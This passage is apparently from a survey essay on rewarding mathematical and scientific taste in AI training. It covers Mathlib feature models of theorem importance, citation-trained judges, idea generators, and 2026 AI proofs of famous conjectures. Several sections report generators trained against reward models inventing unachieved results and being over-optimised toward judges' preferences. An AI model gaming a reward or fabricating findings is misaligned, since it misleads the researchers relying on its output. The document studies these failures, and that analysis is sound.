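- contributors mark it as a main result in the notes at the top of a Mathlib file (3,205 theorems);
- curators put it on one of four lists, such as Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum;
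- its description calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

Any two of these groups share at most a tenth of their combined members, so they amount to three nearly separate tests.

For each theorem, a program measured 15 immediate features, which are available as soon as the theorem is proved. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how well a language model predicts it. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, its depth (the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on) and how evenly the results it uses are spread across subfields. A separate set of features records later use, such as how many later proofs rely on the theorem.

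The model turns each measurement into a percentile within the theorem's subfield and adds up the percentiles with weights:

score = w₁ × (percentile on feature 1) + … + w₁₅ × (percentile on feature 15).

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the singled-out theorems from the rest. Gangloff then tested the weights on files not used in the fitting. The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen singled-out theorem scores higher than a randomly chosen theorem from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

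For comparison, Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from 2024, rated from 0 to 9 how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, without being given the theorems' names.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All immediate features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
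| Immediate features and later use | 0.783 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Immediate features and judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

Once the immediate features were known, later use added essentially nothing to predictions of which theorems mathematicians single out. Several early measurements correlate with mathematicians' choices better than counts of later use do. This is a problem for critics of RLVR, whose argument depends on nothing measurable early on correlating closely enough with value.

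A classifier with an AUROC of 0.78 is still far from reliable. Suppose the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that lets through 1% of the unmarked theorems would let through about 11% of the marked ones. Since marked theorems are rare, only about one in eight of the theorems that pass would be marked, though that is ten times the rate from picking at random.

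The judge improved when it could also read the proof. With the proof, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks. That knowledge would help little in judging a new idea, which is not yet in the canon.

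### How much taste is shared

A reward needs someone's taste to follow, and the three groups could have reflected three different tastes. Gangloff therefore fitted one common set of weights and measured how much of each group's signal it kept:

share = (AUROC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5).

For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems. The common weights score a theorem higher when its proof is long relative to its statement and rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields. They also score it higher when its hypotheses are explicit and its statement is unlike earlier ones.

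Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, but individual mathematicians did differ in taste. For 500 prolific authors on the preprint server arXiv, Gangloff estimated how each author's choice of results for the introduction departed from the average, using one half of the author's papers and then the other. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. Accounting for personal taste improved predictions by less than 0.01.

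Corfield may still be right that mathematicians weigh the reasons for importance differently. Most of his reasons, such as opening a new field, are not among the 15 features, so a disagreement about them would not show up in the weights.

The common weights partly carry over to two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which different communities built on different logical foundations. With only the five features that all three libraries share, Mathlib's weights had an AUROC of 0.769 for distinguishing the famous theorems in Metamath's main collection, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted to that collection.

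The common weights failed on Metamath theorems with descriptive names, where the AUROC was 0.416, worse than guessing. Most of these theorems are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. Much of mathematics depends on them, but a reward built from the common weights would tend to rank them below ordinary lemmas.

The weights seem to largely track difficulty. An automatic prover given 32 attempts at each sampled theorem proved 8% of the singled-out theorems, 17.5% of similar theorems that had not been singled out, and 38% of randomly chosen theorems.

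### Choices made afterwards

Names and lists often date from long after a theorem's discovery, and by then mathematicians have usually reworked its proof. For example, Mathlib's proof that some quintics have no solution in radicals uses Galois groups in their modern form, so a referee in 1831 could not have measured that proof's depth in the library. To limit such hindsight, Gangloff also predicted choices that people made after a given date.

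One test used Mathlib's history. The model learned from the four lists as of a cutoff date, then ranked the library's theorems that were not on a list. Across four cutoffs between January 2024 and July 2025, its AUROC for theorems that curators later added was between 0.80 and 0.85, and the judge did slightly better. But the additions were mostly classical, such as Roth's theorem from the 1950s, which the judge ranked highly. The model was predicting which established landmarks curators would add next, which is much easier than predicting which new theorems will become landmarks.

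In a harder test, Gangloff compared results that later papers had cited by number, as in "Theorem 3.2", with uncited results from the same paper. Gangloff found 4,244 papers from 2010 to 2018 with results of both kinds.

| Predictor of later citation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Immediate features | 0.569 |
| Judge | 0.591 |
| Features and judge | 0.601 |
| Authors' own choices | 0.625 |

Authors choose whether to state a result in the introduction and whether to call it a theorem, a proposition, a corollary or a lemma. These choices predicted citations better than the features and the judge together. Similarly, authors' rankings of their own machine-learning papers predicted citations better than referees' scores did. But many people read only a paper's introduction, so stating a result there may have led to some of its citations.

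Part of the drop from 0.8 to 0.6 comes from the data. Ordinary papers leave many dependencies implicit, so the program could not measure depth as it had in Mathlib. The comparison was also stricter, because every candidate came from the same paper. Some errors in matching citations to numbered results don't explain the low figures, which were nearly the same for the 1,128 papers whose numbering was unambiguous.

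Memory of well-known papers doesn't explain the predictions either. The judge and the other language models all predate 1,418 of the papers, which were posted between November 2025 and August 2026. On these, the judge had an AUROC of 0.70 for predicting which results the authors had stated in the introduction, slightly better than on the older papers.

These tests cover two and a half years for the lists and at most about sixteen years for citations. Both periods are shorter than the 39 years between Galois's submission and Jordan's treatise.

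### A theorem and its near neighbours

During training, a model would write many versions of the same statement, and the reward would have to favour the best one. To test whether the features could do this, Gangloff took 1,467 singled-out theorems and had a language model write variants of each, including special cases, weaker versions and generalisations. An automatic prover confirmed every variant in the test, so correctness could not distinguish them from the original. A typical group had six candidates.

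Weights fitted for this task put the original first in 55% of the groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. But most of this success came from features that measure how predictable a statement is from the preceding text in its file. The author of the file had written that text to lead up to the original theorem, so these features revealed which statement was the original. Without them the figure was 33%, close to the judge's 34%.

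Even the 33% may not reflect what makes a theorem worth stating, because the weights seem to have picked up patterns in how the language model wrote the variants. Gangloff refitted them without one kind of variant, and without the counts of arguments that reveal how a variant was made, then tested them on the missing kind. The refitted weights ranked the original above a special case only 16% of the time.

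Confusing a theorem with a slightly altered copy is a more serious weakness in a reward than in a forecast. Someone using the score to choose what to read in a library can tolerate the confusion, but a model in training could produce thousands of altered copies, and the reward would do little to steer it towards the right one.

### Asking people and models for ratings

One could also ask a language model directly what is interesting, if its answers matched people's. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with 63 online participants. Each participant rated ten of 18 problems, taken or adapted from American school competitions, for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100.

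The models' average ratings of interest accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the team split the participants into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as the two groups agreed with each other. But there were only 18 problems, including "What is 28 + 13?", so a few obvious cases may account for much of the agreement.

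The averages also leave out how much people disagreed. Mishra and colleagues measured roughly how many points one set of ratings would have to move, on average, to match the spread of another. The ratings from two halves of the human participants were 9.5 points apart. The models' ratings were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human ratings, with OpenAI's o3 the furthest. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the distance to 9.1, so a panel of different models might represent the range of human taste better than a single model.

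In the models that reason at length before answering, ratings of interest also closely tracked ratings of difficulty. One accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the other, compared with 47% for the average person. A reward based on such a model's ratings of interest would mostly favour hard problems.

Agreement was much worse on problems written by language models, the kind a reward would have to score. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.34, accounting for only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings. Even this correlation could be due to chance, because the team tested few problems. Models that matched people well on human-written problems did not match them better on these.

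The team also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various reasons for finding a problem interesting matter, such as a simple and elegant statement. Their answers ranged from unimportant to very important. Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question in 50 tries, so they did not reproduce the variety of people's reasons.

None of these participants took part as research mathematicians, but studies of expert opinion suggest that a single score would be too crude for research mathematicians as well. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2015) found that mathematicians' descriptions of proofs vary along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. They also found that beauty has almost nothing to do with simplicity. Quaresma and Graziani surveyed experts on geometric theorems in 2026 and, according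 to Gangloff, report six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. At least two of these, usefulness and historical relevance, depend partly on what happens after a theorem appears.

*Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024), an earlier paper that planned such surveys, also proves that no program can decide, for every theorem generator, whether that generator will ever produce an interesting theorem. The proof leaves open whether a judge can rate a single finished theorem well, which is what a reward requires.

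Gangloff reports that, in science more broadly, GPT-4o could predict which research ideas experts would rate as interesting with an AUROC of about 0.67 (Gu and Krenn, 2024). Another approach uses citations instead of ratings.

*Connected Theorems* (Bérczi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of PageRank to score the influence of 1.88 million theorems from 102,000 published papers. In its main setting, 80% of the weight in a theorem's score goes to later theorems whose proofs cite it. The rest goes to the paper it appears in, any conjecture it tries to settle, and citations in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians. A paper's score depends partly on its authors and journal.

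A theorem has no citations on the day it is published, so its score depends mainly on who wrote it, where it appeared and whether it addresses a known conjecture. Galois's work, an unpublished manuscript by an unknown student, would have scored close to zero. Bérczi and colleagues offer the scores as a complement to expert assessment and have not tested them against experts' ratings. Their network links conjectures, theorems, papers, authors and fields, but has no entries for definitions.

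### Definitions

The critics' argument is mainly about concepts, so Gangloff's results for definitions are more directly relevant to it than the results for theorems. The notes at the top of Mathlib's files also list 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main ones. Gangloff computed the same features for definitions, using the kind of object each one defines as the statement and the expression that defines it as the proof.

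| Predictor | Marked theorems | Marked definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate features | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |

For definitions, later use is the best of the three predictors, and the judge does little better than guessing. Weights fitted on theorems also did little better than guessing on definitions, with an AUROC of 0.522, compared with 0.682 for weights fitted on definitions with the same features.

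One likely reason is that a theorem comes with a proof, which shows how much mathematics was needed to reach it, while a definition has no comparable record. The definition of a group, for example, is short and uses almost no earlier mathematics, and its value lies in theorems that other people proved later. The critics' case is therefore stronger for concepts than for theorems, at least with the features and judge used in this test.

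The evidence for definitions is weaker than the table suggests. Contributors usually label a definition as main when they can already see the theorems in the same file, and the counts of later use appear to include those theorems. A definition may therefore have a high count simply because its file is about it. In that case, the useful information was available when the file was finished, without waiting for other mathematicians to adopt the definition. Later use is also only a moderate predictor, so it leaves much of the contributors' choice unexplained. A newer judge, or features designed for definitions, might predict their choices better.

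Gangloff also tried to forecast use directly. The model took the 7,577 definitions in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 and predicted which would be among the most-used 10% in a 2026 version. The immediate features added nothing to predictions that already included how much each definition was used in 2024. They added at most 0.013 to predictions of which definitions' use would grow most, a gain that could be due to chance.

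Gangloff concludes that the form of a definition does not predict its use. The test supports a narrower claim, because the use a definition had already attracted by 2024 may reflect whatever its form could have predicted. A stronger test would score each definition on the day it entered the library, before it had any record of use, and then track how much it was used.

Gangloff recommends that AI systems exploring mathematics accept new definitions on trial, try to state and prove theorems with them, and keep the ones that turn out to be useful. Sanderson's self-extending library would work in much the same way.

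## Reward models trained on citations

New ideas have not been cited yet, but the citations of older papers are already on record. Developers can train a model to predict an old paper's citation count from its text, and then reward new ideas according to the model's predictions. They can even train this model with RLVR, because a program can check which of two old papers scientists have cited more.

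### A judge of citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, using 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv through 2024. Fields differ in how much they cite, and older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the team paired papers from the same narrow subject category and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 doesn't. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics and under 5% in mathematics.

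The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It makes eight attempts per pair and receives a reward of 1 for each correct choice and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO then trains the judge on these rewards.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of new papers. In each pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The table gives results for the team's best judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

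| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Mathematics pairs in the main test | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Referees' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any such training. Some smaller models improved far more, but partly because they initially gave contradictory answers when the order changed.

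On papers from September to December 2025, which appeared after the release of the Qwen3 model, training raised the judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so it isn't merely relying on memory of famous papers. Tong and colleagues also tested 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training two sizes of Qwen3 model raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in these tests, so the judge doesn't rely only on famous authors or fashionable fields.

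The skill carried over less well to unseen fields. A version trained only on computer science improved by 3.4 points on mathematics and 6.5 on physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 for the version trained on every field. But the computer science version had only about a tenth as many training pairs, which may also have limited its gains.

Tong and colleagues interpret the last two rows of the table as evidence of a general scientific taste. The last row could also mean that the judge has learned what attracts attention. Citations from the first year or two after publication can't easily distinguish these explanations.

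### Training a generator against the judge

The team then used a smaller judge, with 77.3% accuracy on the main test, to train a model that proposes research ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

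If four ideas win three, two, one and no comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages under GRPO are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A proof checker would give four failed proofs the same reward, and training would reinforce none of them. But a tournament always has a winner, so training reinforces the best of four poor ideas as strongly as the best of four good ones.

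Tong and colleagues evaluated the generator by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which ideas had more potential impact. The larger of two trained generators beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 test papers. But when the team repeated the training with a judge not trained on citations, the generator still won on 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the citation data account for 8.5 of the 31.5 points gained. On seed papers from later in 2025, they account for 12.5 of the 33 points gained. The rest of the gain in each case came from optimising towards the preferences of an ordinary language model, which the three evaluating models may well share.

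Scoring the generator's proposals also differs from the task the judge trained on. The judge learned from finished papers with clearly different citation counts, but here it has to rank several follow-ups to one paper. Gangloff's tests on altered theorems suggest that such similar proposals are much harder to rank. The abstracts of finished papers also report results, which a proposal doesn't have yet. A judge that has learned to associate impressive results with citations could reward the generator for inventing them.

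### Rewarding an idea for a given goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to remove that cue. They used a language model to extract the research goal and idea, but not the results, from about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. They then divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five levels, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more.

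A reward model was trained on half the papers to predict each paper's level from its goal and idea. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true levels. The test papers came from the same years as the training papers, so the test did not measure how well the model predicts the levels of later papers.

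It is also unclear what the model learned about ideas. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the training data never includes two ideas for the same goal with different citation records. The model could therefore do well by recognising popular goals, but this wouldn't help it choose between ideas during the generator's training, when all the ideas in a group share a goal. Training a second reward model on the goals alone and measuring how much accuracy it loses would test this.

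The generator first learned to imitate historical ideas from the other half of the papers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it with 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5 points, depending on the predicted level. The generator still invented results, even though they had been left out of the training data. In one sample idea, it wrote that a method for detecting faked faces, which nobody had built, achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets.

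Kale and colleagues used other language models to grade the final ideas, because the reward model's mistakes would have counted as successes if it had graded them. Each grader compared the generated idea with the one the historical paper had pursued for the same goal. The table shows how often each grader considered the generated idea impactful relative to the historical one, over 7,472 goals.

| Grader | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
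|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three graders preferred the final model, but their estimates of its success rate differed by a factor of four. Kale and colleagues also weight each success by the historical idea's citation level. The weighted scores are unreliable because some are lower than the definition allows. For GPT-4.1, a success rate of 81.8% implies a score of at least 2.03, but the paper reports 1.753.

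The comparison avoids one kind of circularity, but it doesn't connect the grades to later use. Only the historical idea has a citation record, so the grader's assessment is the only link between the two ideas. GPT-4o had already predicted such records poorly. In the reward model's test, it picked the right level 23.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, though its rank correlation of 0.35 shows that its predictions partly followed the correct order.

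### Whether language models can stand in for later readers

Some evidence suggests that reward models trained on citations can't recognise conceptual breakthroughs whose value takes decades to show. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of ideas with what researchers went on to publish. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half from the topic name alone. Jiang searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches, and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match.

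The ideas based on the literature scored 0.297 on average, and the others scored 0.119. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on the literature, those it rated higher for novelty and expected impact tended to score lower, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.23.

Jiang's test has data leakage, because Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period the model was meant to predict. The scoring also favours conformity, as Jiang acknowledges, because an idea scores zero if nobody publishes anything similar within 30 months. Original ideas are less likely to resemble a published paper, so the scoring method itself creates part of the negative correlation with novelty.

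In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's ratings. The reward models trained on the researchers' ratings predicted which of two ideas their own researcher preferred 77% and 80% of the time. Each predicted the other researcher's preferences 75% of the time, so the two researchers shared much of their taste. The reward models trained on the language models' ratings predicted the researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time. The language models were therefore poor substitutes for either researcher, though some of the gap may be because their reward models were also given a literature review that the other two were not.

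Gu and colleagues then trained idea generators against these reward models. The two researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons, but both results could be due to chance.

The team also used a second model to penalise invented findings, repackaged work and impractical plans. One of the language models preferred the full version's ideas to those of a generator trained without these penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. Removing the taste reward did less damage, with the full version winning 51 of 76. This is a small example of over-optimisation, since the taste reward worked well only when other checks limited it.

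None of these projects shows that a generated idea led to anything. Tong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both say they did not carry out their ideas, and Kale and colleagues report only the graders' opinions. Jiang's best matches are papers that other people wrote independently.

### How far ahead the labels look

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations summed over all future years, but they can count only the citations it has received so far. Other projects fix a horizon. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) predicts citations five years after publication for 2 million papers. *MIRAI* (2026) predicts impact one to five years ahead and explains that shorter horizons let recent papers contribute to training, while longer ones give a more stable measure of influence.

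| Data | Papers from | Time for citations to accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, training | Through 2024 | About 1 to 34 years |
| Tong and colleagues, test on later papers | 2025 | About 7 to 19 months |
| Kale and colleagues | 2010–2024 | About 1 to 16 years |
| Cao and colleagues | 2005–2020 | 5 years |
| *MIRAI* | Varies | 1 to 5 years |
| Jiang | 2023–2025 | Up to 30 months |

The first row covers decades because arXiv opened in 1991. A paper from 1995 can therefore count as a success if people began to cite it in 2010, but it counts as a failure today if they will not begin until 2040. Suppose paper A gets 20 citations a year for five years and then none, and paper B gets 2 a year for ten years and then 30 a year. A leads 100 to 10 after five years and 100 to 20 after ten. For the next few years, the gap is too small for the pair to qualify. B becomes the right answer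 only after year 15, when it leads 170 to 100.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after a slow start, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. They report accuracy by field but not by decade, so we can't tell from their results how accurately the judge assesses such papers. If one paper in a thousand is a sleeping beauty, only about 0.2% of pairs contain one, so the judge could get all of those pairs wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

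Kale and colleagues average a paper's citations over the years since publication, which penalises late recognition in a different way. If a paper from 2010 gets no citations for 13 years and then 20 a year, it has 60 citations after 16 years. Its average is 3.75 a year, which puts it in the second-lowest level. A three-year-old paper with the same 60 citations is in the second-highest level.

Any label for a longer horizon has to come from older work. *MIRAI* gives the rule for a model trained in year T: it can learn the n-year outcome of a paper from year y only if

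y + n ≤ T.

For a horizon of 39 years, as in Galois's case, a model trained in 2026 could learn only from papers published in 1987 or earlier. Its designers would have to assume that the signs of a good idea have not changed since then, which is the comparability condition for surrogates.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) offers some reassurance over a shorter period. It describes models trained on publication outcomes instead of citations, with accuracy ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management research, a model trained on decade-old decisions still did better than leading language models and panels of experts. Journals' preferences in that field evidently change slowly, but the papers they accept are not necessarily the ones people use decades later.

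Awards for older papers cover a longer period. The Association for Computational Linguistics, for example, honours papers from 10 and 25 years earlier. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compares 72 winners of such awards at AI conferences with 720 other papers from the same conferences and years. Winning had a correlation of 0.64 with a measure of each paper's influence on later papers, about 30% higher than its correlation with citations. *Crystal* (2026) finds that even counts of only high-impact citations don't fully explain which papers win. Seventy-two winners are too few to train a judge of this kind, but they could help to test one.

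### Models that have not read the outcome

Old papers pose another problem, because modern language models have been trained on what people later wrote about them. *SciImpact* (2026) includes a task in which a model must pick which of two papers won a Nobel prize. A model trained on text about the prizes could answer from memory, without judging either paper. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) finds that how well models remember a paper predicts its impact even when the paper had almost no citations at the time of training, apparently because the training data included other discussion of it.

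*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a language model to ignore what happened after a cut-off date fails because models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge date from after it.

Cao and colleagues took more care with their data. They gave their system each paper's references with only the citations those references had at the time. However, the language models inside the system had learned from later text. The team replies that the language models made the worst predictions when used alone, so they can't have been recalling citation counts. But a model can learn from later text that a topic became important without recalling any citation counts.

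The stricter approach is to train a new model on old text alone. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, did this for every cut-off year from 2013 to 2025, using papers, patents and educational web pages. They identify three ways in which the future can leak into a model:

- its training text may contain later ideas and terms;
- its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, may have single pieces for words that only became common later;
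- its training may use links between papers that come from later citations.

They rebuilt all three for each year. The models turn a document into a list of numbers that another program can use for predictions, and they generally performed as well as earlier models without such restrictions. A researcher could use the 2013 model to rate papers from 2014 and compare the ratings with the papers' citations in 2026. That would be a clean test over twelve years, but the series can't go back further because the web pages start in 2013.

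Other projects use much earlier cut-offs. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on English books and newspapers published before 1905. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 knowledge cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) explains how to check such models for leaks of later information, using 2,344 dated historical events. The researchers measured how improbable a description of each event was under the probabilities the model assigned, which should rise for events after the cut-off. They then asked the model questions to test whether it could recall the events.

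There seems to be no published test yet in which one of these models judges ideas whose later fate is known. The talkie project instead proposes testing whether a model could itself arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation. It also cites DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

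A test of recognition could be easier, since the model would only have to choose between ideas already written down. But a judge with a 1905 cut-off could still learn what predicts use 40 years ahead only from ideas dating from 1865 or earlier. Researchers would then check its judgements of ideas from 1905 against the record as of 1945. Their sample would need to include forgotten papers from 1905 as well as famous ones. They would also need more suitable training text, because *GPT-1905* learned only from English sources, and Einstein published his 1905 papers in German.

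## What AI systems trained on checkable problems have produced

A reward model trained on citations is meant to recognise good ideas from their descriptions. Developers might not need one if the hardest problems can be solved only with good concepts, because rewarding solutions would then favour those concepts too. AI systems solved many famous problems in 2026, so we can check their proofs for new concepts.

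### Why hard problems might be enough

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel discussed the fear that an AI system might prove the Riemann hypothesis without improving mathematicians' understanding. Since general concepts make complicated problems easier, he asked whether a proof without them would even be simpler to find.

This reply to the critics relies on the fact that training can reinforce a concept without recognising it, as in the quintic example. How strongly training reinforces the concept depends on how many passing attempts contain it, and therefore on how easily the model can solve the problem without it. Suppose a model uses a new concept to find a proof once in 10,000 attempts.

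| How often the model finds a direct proof | Share of correct proofs that use the concept |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 attempts | 9% |
| Once in 10,000 | 50% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The reply works in the last row. But a harder problem helps only if it makes direct proofs rarer relative to conceptual ones. A stronger model can make direct proofs relatively more common, because it can carry out very long calculations without errors, and the concept's share of the reward then falls.

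Fermat's Last Theorem supports the reply less than it seems to. The theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it by connecting two large theories, those of elliptic curves and modular forms, and no elementary proof is known. Mathematicians had already built much of both theories for other reasons. A system rewarded only for proving Fermat's theorem would have had to build them without any reward along the way.

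### Three routes to a proof

Sanderson described three ways in which an AI system might prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they are useful for sorting the results of 2026.

The system might connect existing fields. Sanderson's example is a conversation between the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Montgomery had a formula for the spacing of the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis, and Dyson recognised it from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A system that knows both subjects could find such a match without a chance meeting.

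The system might instead build a new theory, as mathematicians did for elliptic curves, or produce an enormously long argument from existing ideas. Sanderson expected people to understand connections most easily, because one only has to show them the two things being connected. A new theory would take longer to learn, and understanding a very long argument would require a separate effort.

The reply from hard problems implies that the second route will occur at least some of the time. Patel blurred the line between the first two routes when he suggested that general relativity merely connects special relativity with an existing kind of geometry. This leaves out the equivalence principle, which Einstein did not find in the geometry. The principle is that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

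### What the proofs contain

Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 pairs at distance 1 but 288 at distance √5, because a move of one step along one axis and two along the other can go in eight directions, while a single step can go in only four. Larger grids allow distances with more directions, but the number of directions grows more slowly than any power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the count stays below n^1.1, n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1 once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved this by finding arrangements that exceed one such power for arbitrarily large n.

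Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the system's argument proved relationships between known concepts and that mathematicians could follow it. By this account, the disproof took the first route, but Patel was relaying other people's judgement and said he couldn't follow the argument himself.

Sanderson gave Erdős problem 1196 as another example of the same route. A set of whole numbers is called primitive if no member divides another. The problem is to determine whether, for every such set, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a is at most 1, plus an error that vanishes as the smallest member grows.

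1. Imagine a random walk through the whole numbers that repeatedly multiplies its current number by a power of a prime.
2. The von Mangoldt function assigns log p to each power of a prime p and 0 to every other number. Its values over the divisors of m add up to log m. For 12, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.
3. Using this function to weight the steps, one can make the walk visit each large number m with a probability of about 1/(m log m).
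4. A number that the walk visits divides every number it visits later. The walk can therefore visit at most one member of a primitive set.
5. The probabilities of visiting the different members therefore add up to at most 1, and so, apart from the error, does the sum in the question.

The proof introduces no new definition, but it is the first to use two standard tools, random walks and the von Mangoldt function, together on this problem. Sanderson said that anyone who knows the field could develop the idea further, which makes it a good candidate for reuse.

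The strongest evidence about the reply comes from OpenAI's system, which proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October. Like the full Riemann hypothesis, it concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The full hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker and says only that their real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one needed none. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it drew partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

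This counts against the reply, because the system solved the problem by connecting existing ideas, even though the problem was about as hard as any and experts thought solving it would require a new idea. The connections may still turn out to be very fruitful. In October, Radziwiłł and others were working through the proof to see what else they could do with it.

At the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. Leslie Valiant conjectured the result in 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs show that the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

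Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains what these proofs establish but not how they work, so we can't use it to assign them to a route. It also says that nobody knows whether they will help with the more famous question of P versus NP. Comparing the two proofs could show whether both systems introduced the same auxiliary definition. If they did, that would be some evidence that the definition is natural, though weaker evidence than if their training data didn't overlap.

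On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams estimates is more than people had ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Checking it took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

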